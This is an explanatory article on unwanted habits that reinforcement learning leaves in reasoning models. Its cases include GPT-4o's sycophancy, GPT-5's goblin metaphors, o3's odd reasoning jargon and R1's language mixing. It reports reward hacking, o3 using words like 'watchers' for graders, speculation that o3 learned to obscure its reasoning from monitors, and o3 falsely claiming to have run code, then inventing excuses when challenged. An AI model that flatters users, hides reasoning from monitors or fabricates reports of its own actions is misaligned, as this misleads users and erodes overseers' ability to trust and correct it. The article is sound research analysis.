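# Persistent Behavioural Artifacts of Reinforcement Learning in Reasoning Models

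## Reinforcement learning after pretraining, and what counts as a persistent artifact

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known early example. Much of the training for such models is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score covers only a small part of what the model writes, but training also makes the other features of a high-scoring answer more likely, including its wording, the language it is written in and its tool calls. Some of these features become habits that nobody asked for. A persistent artifact is such a habit that continues after users or developers have tried to stop it, including through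 further training.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base model was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and then on another 100 billion in a "midtraining" stage that favoured mathematics, code and question answering. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, these stages took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Everything after them, called post-training, took about nine days.

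Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, often written by other models. Olmo 3's reasoning variant learned from about 2.3 million pieces of reasoning by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). A model trained this way can pick up its teachers' mannerisms as well as their methods, which matters when tracing where a habit came from.

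After SFT, many developers train on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that prediction becomes the score. Olmo 3 instead uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model. A model can also replace the people who compare answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs for its helpfulness reward model and had one of its earlier models pick the better answer in each pair.

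Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), named in *Tulu 3* (2024), keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verification function. This function checks, for example, whether a mathematical answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgement. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen reward hacking in long RL runs, where models found answers that scored well with the reward model without being good.

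DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero shows the parts of an RL run in their simplest form, because DeepSeek applied RL directly to a base model without SFT. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each, producing 512 complete attempts, or rollouts. A grader scores each rollout, and here it was a set of rules that checked the final answer and the format. After 10,400 steps, the model's average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. DeepSeek named three intermediate checkpoints between the base model and the finished R1, which went through SFT and RL twice.

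### GRPO and the push on an unrewarded phrase

A raw score is a poor guide by itself, since a correct answer to an easy question provides very little information for training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, therefore compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same task. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second large network to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO doesn't need that network, which saves considerable memory. *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026) describes GRPO as the de facto algorithm for training large reasoning models.

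Each answer in the group gets a number, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. When the grader scores only the final result, every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so a turn of phrase gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

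Suppose a model answers one question eight times and four answers are correct. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Suppose also that a stock phrase appears in three of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. Training then pushes the phrase up three times and down once, for a net push of +2, although nothing in the grader rewards it.

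Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule. In a group of G answers, n of them correct, take any feature that appears in k⁺ correct answers and k⁻ wrong ones. The push on the feature is proportional to

√(n(G − n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

which for the example gives 4 × (3/4 − 1/4) = 2. The direction depends only on whether the feature is more common among the correct answers than among the wrong ones. If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, there is no contrast and no push. The derivation leaves out two brakes that real training applies: a limit on how far one update can move the model, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of it. The second brake can be weaker than it sounds. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty held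 back recent drift and not the total. DAPO, a variant that *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) covers, drops the penalty entirely.

A single group of answers is weak evidence that a phrase is linked to correctness. If four of the eight answers are correct and four contain the phrase by chance, three of the four with the phrase will be correct in 16 of the 70 possible arrangements, and only one will be correct in another 16. Over many tasks, these chance pushes for and against the phrase tend to cancel. A phrase becomes steadily more common when it correlates with correctness, perhaps because the model's more careful answers happen to contain it. Abdulsalam and colleagues offer their rule only as an argument about the direction of the push, and it does not predict how fast a behaviour will spread over a training run.

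A rare correct answer gets a large advantage, which can reinforce a phrase even if it appears more often in wrong answers. If only one of the eight answers is correct, its advantage is √7, about 2.65, while each wrong answer gets only −0.38. A phrase in the correct answer and two of the wrong ones therefore gets a push of about +1.9. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that the formula gives a rare correct answer this large advantage even when the model reached it by luck. This is partly due to the division by the standard deviation, which enlarges advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits this division, lowers the single correct answer's advantage to 0.875. It also lowers the push in the four-correct example from +2 to +1,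 so the phrase there is still reinforced.

RL can also limit unwanted behaviours. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on an invented grammar in which they could check every step, and based the reward only on the final symbol. They compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate successful answers in full. Rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts. These stayed rare under GRPO because they also appeared in failed answers, where GRPO penalised them. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) found that one model's reliance on irrelevant features fell from 39% to around 17% over 2,000 steps of RLVR.

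In tasks where a model acts over many steps, the counting rule predicts that pointless repeated actions should fade, because they appear often in failed attempts. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) found that they did not fade, and that the model grew more consistent in some of them. One plausible reason is that all answers share the same weights, so strengthening a useful action in one situation can also strengthen a similar but useless action in another. The counting rule is best read as an account of how an unrewarded habit can start. Whether a particular habit grows has to be tested by experiment. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), for example, found that an agent learned to associate an irrelevant cue with its search tool.

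### When the grader likes the habit: GPT-4o in April 2025

In the phrase example, the habit does not affect the score. In RLHF and other training that scores outputs by people's reactions, the unwanted behaviour may itself raise the score. The general problem is old. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a game-playing agent that subverted its environment because its designers had specified the reward badly.

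On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, since it answered without writing long reasoning first, but OpenAI trained it by the same sequence of SFT and then RL. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI traced this to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. It wrote that this signal, together with other changes, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a less specific explanation, that the update had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

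This is an informed guess by OpenAI, which was best placed to make one. The company called it an early assessment and gave no results from training the same update without the thumbs signal. The system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation) may also have been a cause, and an OpenAI employee at first blamed it for the flattery. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) compared the prompts from before and after the first repair. The older one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference.

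Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which by its own account quickly mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began replacing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Willison interpreted the prompt change as a stopgap until the older model was restored. So an instruction reduced the flattery, but OpenAI still judged that it had to replace the model. OpenAI published no figure for how much flattery remained under the new prompt, so the amount is unknown.

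Its tests before release had missed the problem. Standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of the evaluations that decided the release measured flattery. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that small interventions would be enough and expected a full solution to require changes in how companies train models. A year later, Willison (2026) quoted figures from Anthropic on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, and in 38% of those about spirituality. Flattery as a general tendency therefore continued after the episode, but the GPT-4o case only partly supports the stronger claim that one model's trained habit resisted correction.

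### Three questions that define a persistent artifact

A behaviour is a persistent artifact if training produced it, it was unwanted, and it survives instructions, corrections or more training. Each condition requires its own kind of evidence, and for most known cases the evidence is good for one or two conditions and thin for the rest.

The most direct way to answer the first question is to give the same tasks to checkpoints from before and after a training stage. Olmo 3 is useful here because the Allen Institute released its intermediate checkpoints and training data. The release includes models trained with RL directly from the base model, which helps separate the effect of RL from that of SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to study how models choose between risky options. The reasoning and conversational versions chose differently, but the difference was already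 present after SFT, and neither DPO nor RL produced any systematic change.

A comparison of this kind shows the stage at which a behaviour appeared, but not what in that stage caused it. Finding the cause requires training again with one thing changed, such as the reward or the data, and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Even then, the result can be misleading because of the starting model. Ettinger and colleagues warn that if midtraining data contain the test questions, training on a spurious reward can raise scores as much as training on the true one, so an improvement after RL may not be due to what the reward measured. They screened their RL data against the earlier training data for this reason. Outsiders can rarely do any of this with commercial models, because developers seldom publish intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues note that even Qwen 3 32B, whose weights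 are public, has no released base model.

Whether a behaviour was unwanted depends on what the trainers wanted. During training, R1-Zero suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often as it rechecked its work. It also mixed English and Chinese within a single piece of reasoning. The grading criteria required neither behaviour, but DeepSeek celebrated the first as an "aha moment" and treated the second as a defect. The best evidence of what trainers wanted is a written standard that predates the behaviour. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should act, discouraged flattery before the GPT-4o update. Where no such document exists, an explicit instruction from the user or developer can serve as the standard, since a model that breaks it is not doing what was wanted. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*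 (2025) groups several unintended effects under the name "RLVR tax", including poorer calibration, fewer refusals to answer when the model lacks the answer, and a drift away from instructions.

Persistence is a matter of degree. The easiest test is to run the same tasks repeatedly with and without an instruction that forbids the behaviour, and compare the rates. A behaviour that disappears under the instruction was only a default. Correcting the model mid-conversation is a slightly different test, because the model's mistake is already in its context. The hardest test to run is retraining. DeepSeek tried this on the language mixing by adding a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. A behaviour can therefore continue despite a prompt but change under a new reward, so saying that it "persists" is of little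 use without naming the remedy that failed.

### What else can look like an artifact

A model may break an instruction because it cannot follow it. For example, a model that exceeds a 50-word limit may be bad at counting words. Repeating or rewording the request can help show whether the model is able to comply. Testing an earlier checkpoint also helps. If that checkpoint kept to the limit, the change came with later training, though the model may have either lost the skill or stopped using it. Abdulsalam and colleagues used repeated attempts on a large scale, giving their pretrained model 1,024 tries at each of 80 hard problems. It solved 17.5% of the problems, but none from the two hardest groups. The model may still be able to solve the problems it failed, because 1,024 failures show only that success is rare.

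Some habits last only for a single conversation. A model's weights do not change while a user talks to it, but each reply depends on the text so far, so a model that has used an odd word twice is likely to use it again. Starting a new conversation removes this effect. In products that carry notes from one conversation to the next, however, earlier conversations can still influence later ones. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

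Behaviour inherited from earlier training stages is the hardest to separate from RL's own effects, because RL works on whatever the model already produces. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately include samples of reasoning, so even its base model has been trained on the style that RL later rewards. DeepSeek traced R1-Zero's language mixing to the base model's training on text in several languages. Researchers disagree on how general this is. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) surveys work which finds that base models already have internal representations for behaviours such as backtracking, and that RL mostly teaches a model when to use them. Some of this work goes further and holds that RL adds no new abilities and only makes a model more likely to use existing ones at the first attempt.

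In the grammar experiment, by contrast, the model trained with RL solved problems from the two hardest groups within 16 attempts, using compressed steps that had never appeared in its pretraining data. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. It solved 4 of 40 circuits even at the hardest level. RL seems able to assemble new procedures from old parts, at least in tasks as well defined as these.

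The dispute matters less than it might seem for unwanted habits. If a quirk appears in one in a thousand answers before RL and one in three afterwards, it originated in pretraining, but RL made it a problem, so it is reasonable to count it as a product of RL. If the quirk was just as common before RL, RL at most failed to remove it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the quirk's rate at the checkpoint where RL started. A model can also learn during RL to act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, which is known as reward-seeking. Counting phrases before and after RL may miss this change.

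## Word habits in GPT-5 answers and in o3's reasoning text

From late 2025 to the spring of 2026, ChatGPT mentioned goblins more and more often, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to one reward, which makes it one of the better documented verbal quirks caused by training. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, used stranger words in the reasoning text it wrote before answering, and researchers still disagree about where they came from.

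### The goblins and the Nerdy personality

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It says the rise may have started before GPT-5.1.

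The rise was much larger with GPT-5.4, and users noticed. In the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 reported three mentions of goblins in four messages, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

OpenAI then looked at where the word occurred. ChatGPT let users pick a personality, and the one called "Nerdy" came with a system prompt asking for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses shared the remaining 33.3% of mentions, so the ratio between the two rates is

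(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as the average response elsewhere. (A reply that mentions goblins three times counts three times.) OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

A prompt that asks for playfulness will draw playful words out of almost any model, so this concentration alone does not show that training is responsible. The growth between releases is harder to explain by the prompt. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* cites a chart from OpenAI in which goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881%, or about fortyfold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. This increase led OpenAI to suspect that its training for personalities was amplifying the word.

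OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that the model had produced during RL for the same task, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with those words higher than the others.

Comparing outputs for the same task is the right test because it rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both mentions of goblins and high scores. GRPO also compares outputs for the same task, although OpenAI does not name the algorithm it used.

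The 76.2% is a share of datasets and does not measure how much higher the scores were. If the words had no bearing on the score, about half the datasets would lean each way. The smallest audit that could produce this figure has 21 datasets, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time, and the same share would be even less likely in a larger audit. It is less clear whether the grader favoured the creatures themselves or a general playfulness in the answers that happened to contain them, but the model would learn the words either way.

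### How the habit reached other prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without that prompt. The company found that the rate of creature words rose during training by nearly the same proportion in samples with the prompt and in samples without it.

The word can become more common both with and without the prompt while a large gap remains between the two rates. Suppose it appears 78 times in 10,000 answers with the prompt and once in 10,000 without it. If both rates grow tenfold, the word is still 78 times as common with the prompt, but users without the prompt see it ten times as often as before.

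OpenAI interprets the parallel rise as transfer, meaning that a style rewarded under one prompt spread to answers under other prompts. This is plausible, since the same weights produce all of the answers. But the two rates would also rise together if they had a common cause, such as another reward or a batch of training data that favoured goblins under every prompt. The main evidence against a common cause is that the Nerdy reward stood out in the audit. Repeating the training without that reward would settle the question, but OpenAI reports no such run.

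The increase was less uniform across the released models. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, according to PC Gamer, goblin mentions rose by 737% under the "Quirky" personality, 265% under "Friendly" and 64% under the default, but fell under "Efficient" and "Professional". One personality had a fortyfold rise, far out of proportion to the default's. The training measurements follow samples within training, while the release figures compare finished products that people use for different purposes. Later training stages may also have reduced the word's use in some personalities. Still, the release figures suggest that the habit spread unevenly, and mostly to personalities that resemble Nerdy.

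OpenAI also describes a slower route, a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded examples contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the model's rollouts.
4. OpenAI uses some of those rollouts as examples for SFT.
5. The model that learns from them produces the word even more readily.

The fourth step removes a check, because SFT trains the model to imitate everything in its examples, good or bad. In Abdulsalam and colleagues' grammar experiment, this included invalid shortcuts. A word in the SFT data can therefore persist after the reward that first favoured it is gone.

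OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The data therefore contained the examples needed for the loop, but OpenAI does not estimate how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from them and how much from RL.

Other researchers expect this kind of inheritance to be common. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* uses the term "direct inertia" for behaviour that passes from one model to the next without anyone choosing it. It cites experiments in which a student model picked up its teacher's liking for some target, even though a filtering model that had been told the target had screened the training data for it. Deleting every example that mentions a goblin might therefore leave some of the style that produced them.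 Forethought nevertheless expects narrow, easily noticed behaviours to be fairly easy to reverse, because developers can write training data against them, and the goblin habit is very easy to notice.

### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. The retirement changed which prompts people were using, but not the model. If Nerdy's users had moved to other personalities and seen goblin mentions at the average rate for those, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%.

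OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered examples containing those words out of its training data. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is the best evidence in the case that the habit no longer depended on the prompt and that it had persisted into a new model.

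OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures clearly relevant to the user's request. OpenAI does not report how often GPT-5.5 mentions these creatures with and without the instruction, so it is unclear how well the model follows it. The company did publish a command that deletes the instruction and restarts Codex, which would let anyone make the comparison.

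Shortly before OpenAI published its explanation, Bowman (2026) ran a similar but small test, described in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. Bowman asked five GPT-5 models short questions, ten times each, first with no system prompt and then with the full Codex prompt, which includes a ban on goblins. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. GPT-5.4 chose it three times without the prompt and never with it. But when asked to name a creature starting with "G", GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times with the prompt and never without it. That question also told the model to ignore its system prompt, which may have drawn attention to the forbidden word. These results are weak evidence in either direction, because Bowman tried each question only ten times and the Codex prompt contains much besides the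 ban.

PC Gamer's writer compared the Codex instruction to a band-aid and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. This seems fair for GPT-5.5. The changes to the reward and the data are a more serious attempt, but OpenAI's account dates from April 2026 and doesn't cover any model trained after those changes. Tests of later models could show whether the changes worked, but they would need to cover the other creatures too, in case the habit moves to a new animal.

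### Doubts about the explanation

Arena, an outside service where people compare the answers of different models, plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and confirmed the increase. Arena adds no instruction against these words, so its figures for GPT-5.5 show how often the model uses them when it isn't told to avoid them.

Bowman, however, could hardly find the habit. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked for a creature, a favourite word or a topic for a conversation about fantasy. Bowman took this as evidence against an origin in RLHF and leaned towards the idea that coding personas sometimes triggered the habit, but OpenAI later attributed it to a reward. The tests probably missed the habit because it consists of metaphors in longer, informal answers, and a one-word reply is too short to contain one. One reader told Bowman that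 GPT-5.5 had mentioned goblins every other turn when instructed to be wry.

Before OpenAI published its account, people offered several other explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a few human raters had liked the image and that training had exaggerated their taste. Andy Ayrey suspected heavy RL on programming, since engineers often describe baffling faults as "cursed". A Hacker News commenter suggested that words like "gremlin" are an efficient way to say that a system has hidden complexity. Alexander came closest, although OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward drew on people's judgements or a model's.

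The other guesses may still explain why the model mentioned goblins before it was rewarded for doing so, which OpenAI does not explain. RL can only amplify a word that the model already writes now and then, and programmers' slang is a likely source. OpenAI also does not show that the Nerdy reward caused the first rise, after GPT-5.1. Its audit came months later, in response to GPT-5.4. There is good evidence that this reward made the habit worse, but weaker evidence that it accounts for the habit's whole history. Tools for tracing behaviours to particular training examples, covered later, could help to settle this.

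### New jargon and repeated filler in o3

The goblins appeared in answers that a grader scored for style. But if a grader checks only the final result, the reasoning text can drift far from ordinary English without reducing the reward, as long as the results stay good.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is the best-known example. Its reasoning included passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In a joint study of scheming (covert pursuit of goals other than the developer's), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, searched for such words by comparing how often each word occurred in the reasoning and in general web text, then picking out the extreme outliers. This works well for overused words, such as "disclaim" or "overshadow", but is less suited to finding an ordinary word that has taken on a new meaning.

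Bronson Schoen of Apollo and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found several words of the second kind in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They studied checkpoints from a stretch of RL that was meant to improve o3's abilities and came before any safety training. Across five test scenarios, early checkpoints rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later checkpoints used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be monitoring or grading the model. Finding these terms took extensive reading by hand. (What o3 did with its beliefs about graders is the subject of a later section.)

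GPT-5 has a similar habit with the word "Redwood". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to other groups, such as the AI safety group Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In their five scenarios, it used "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

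The checkpoints are good evidence that RL produced the new jargon, because they show it growing within a single stage of training. They also show two kinds of strange vocabulary. Words like "watchers" have a fairly stable use once a reader has worked it out, but the repeated "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to have no stable use, and the dispute is about where these came from.

One explanation for o3's word habits is that training put pressure on its reasoning text. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* (2026), an essay its author says was written in an afternoon, speculates that OpenAI rewarded o3 for results it got by cheating but penalised it for reasoning openly about cheating, so the model learned to write obscurely. Around the time of o3's release, OpenAI published a warning that such penalties teach models to hide their intentions, which the essay takes as a hint that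 this had happened.

A commenter on the essay found it implausible that o3 had learned to write obscurely to evade monitors, for two reasons. People at OpenAI had understood the danger before they trained o3. And a separate study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors reading o3's reasoning could detect what it was doing about as well as with o4-mini and Kimi K2, and better than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is much cleaner to read. The monitors should have done worse if o3 had learned to evade them. The objection is strong but does not completely rule out some pressure on the text.

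The same commenter pointed to an explanation from Schoen, who has seen o3's reasoning from several stages of its training. Schoen mainly suspects the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. On this view, the worst passages came from safety training, after the RL that had improved o3's abilities.

The published extracts complicate this a little, because those from a late checkpoint before safety training already contain "vantage of conversation", "parted of conversation" and, in brackets, "makes illusions". At least some of the odd words therefore predate the SFT stage. The two findings are consistent if RL introduced the vocabulary and SFT made it more repetitive. In that case, a later stage of o3's training would have aggravated an artifact of an earlier one. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without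 the checkpoints.

A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* suggests a simpler explanation, comparing the change to the way a language drifts when nothing rewards writing like a human. The commenter doubts that o3 wrote this way for efficiency, since efficiency gives no reason to repeat a word several times in a row. Drift explains why nothing stopped the odd words, but not why these particular words spread or why o3 went so much further than other models trained on checkable answers.

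Odd vocabulary is also a poor measure of how well people can monitor a model, because reasoning in plain English can still leave out what a monitor needs. In *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI 'Thinks'*, Wright (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests found a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decrease to models becoming more intelligent rather than to changes in their architecture. None of these findings concerns odd vocabulary. The section on instruction following covers whether models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning.

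### Mixed languages and unreadable reasoning

In an earlier case of reasoning text drifting under RL, DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. The mixing may have been useful, because performance fell slightly when DeepSeek suppressed it.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tested this on models that reason in both languages. They identified RLVR as the critical stage at which mixing appears. This is compatible with DeepSeek's view that the mixing came from multilingual pretraining data, since pretraining can supply the ability to switch languages and RL can make switching common. Forcing a model to stay in one language lowered its accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier (a probe) to predict whether a switch would help or harm the reasoning. Using it to guide the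 model's choices raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

Together, the two results suggest that some language switches help and others hurt. Li and colleagues conclude that mixing is strategic, not just a byproduct of multilingual training. The 5.6-point drop is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because forcing a model to write in a way it did not learn during RL may disrupt it whether or not the mixing helps. A model that learned to reason in one language from the start might lose much less, as DeepSeek's small loss suggests.

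A 2025 paper by the researcher Jozdien reported that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote gibberish in their reasoning. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal and rarely seen anything like it, suspected a fault in the servers that ran the model. Because R1's weights are public, many companies offer it, and some set it up badly.

In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jozdien's code and a different company's servers. R1 answered 100 difficult science questions three times each, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o rated how hard its reasoning was to read.

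| | Original servers (Targon) | New servers (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

On the new servers, no answer scored above 5 for illegibility, whereas at least a fifth of the original answers had scored in the most illegible range. Both companies appear to have run R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, but the version with readable reasoning was also more capable. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% on the new servers. This suggests that the original setup was at fault.

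Jozdien found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence did not support some of its claims. A fault in how a company runs a model can therefore be mistaken for an artifact of training. Such a fault is unlikely to explain o3's new jargon, which grew from one checkpoint to the next.

Jozdien argued that unreadable reasoning might still help a model more than writing nothing, even if it helps less than readable reasoning would. In an earlier test with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, Jozdien had found very little overall relationship between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the more readable attempts did noticeably better or worse. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that the new experiment compares gibberish only with readable reasoning. Comparing it with writing nothing would require stopping the model where its text becomes unreadable and making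 it answer. If accuracy fell, that would suggest the unreadable part had helped. nostalgebraist suspects that accuracy would barely fall for R1 on the faulty servers.

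## Invented tool use in o3 and in controlled training runs

A false report of an action is harder to catch than odd vocabulary, because chatbot users often cannot see whether the model ran a program or looked something up. Such reports are one form of tool hallucination, in which a model calls or describes a tool that does not exist, or uses an irrelevant tool as if it fitted the request. OpenAI's o3 became the best-known case in 2025, but most of the evidence about causes comes from experiments on models with public weights.

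### Transluce's conversations with o3

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI models, tested a pre-release version of o3. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues (2025) describe the results in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. Human testers and AI agents held over 1,000 conversations with the model. It had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run code. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have done so on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

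In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a large number and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the user questioned this, o3 replied that it had overwhelming statistical evidence that the number was prime. This sounded plausible because programs usually test large numbers with many random checks, but o3 had not run any test. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a copying error and maintained that the program had produced a real prime. It could not supply that prime, claiming that a clipboard glitch had lost the number and that it had already closed the Python interpreter.

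After the user's corrections, o3 changed what it said about the number but still claimed to have run a program. Repeating the claim is weaker evidence of a trained habit than making it in the first place, because by then the false story was part of the conversation. The 71 transcripts also don't show how often ordinary users would encounter the behaviour, since Transluce was looking for it. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models claimed to have run code more often than its GPT models. This is consistent with a cause in the training of reasoning models, but the two families differ in too many ways to identify that cause.

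Transluce proposed several causes. If training rewards only the final outcome, a model that admits it cannot do a task gets no more reward than one that bluffs, and the bluff is sometimes right. The grader may also have mistakenly rewarded fake tool calls, for example when a model pretended to run a program and then gave the correct answer. Another possible cause is that OpenAI discards o3's reasoning text from earlier turns. When a user asks how o3 found a large prime, o3 no longer has that reasoning and has to reconstruct what happened, and running a program is a likely method. This could explain o3's elaborate defence of its claim better than it explains the original claim. Transluce tested none of these explanations on o3, which would have required changes to OpenAI's training or to its handling of the reasoning text.

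### What developers report about o3 and later models

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, which reports the company's own test results, describes models that use tools such as Python while reasoning. A version tested without Python may therefore have continued a routine it had learned with access to Python.

The card also reports that on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated facts at a rate of 33%, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. It also answered more questions correctly, 59% against 47%. If these are all shares of the full set of questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 left 8%, so for every hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones.

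The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, where o3's hallucination rate was 51% and o1's was 44%. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims, both right and wrong, and wrote that the cause needed more research. A weaker tendency to withhold claims would be consistent with both the invented facts and the invented code runs. But OpenAI also trained o1 with large-scale RL, so the comparison does not show that RL in general caused o3's higher hallucination rates.

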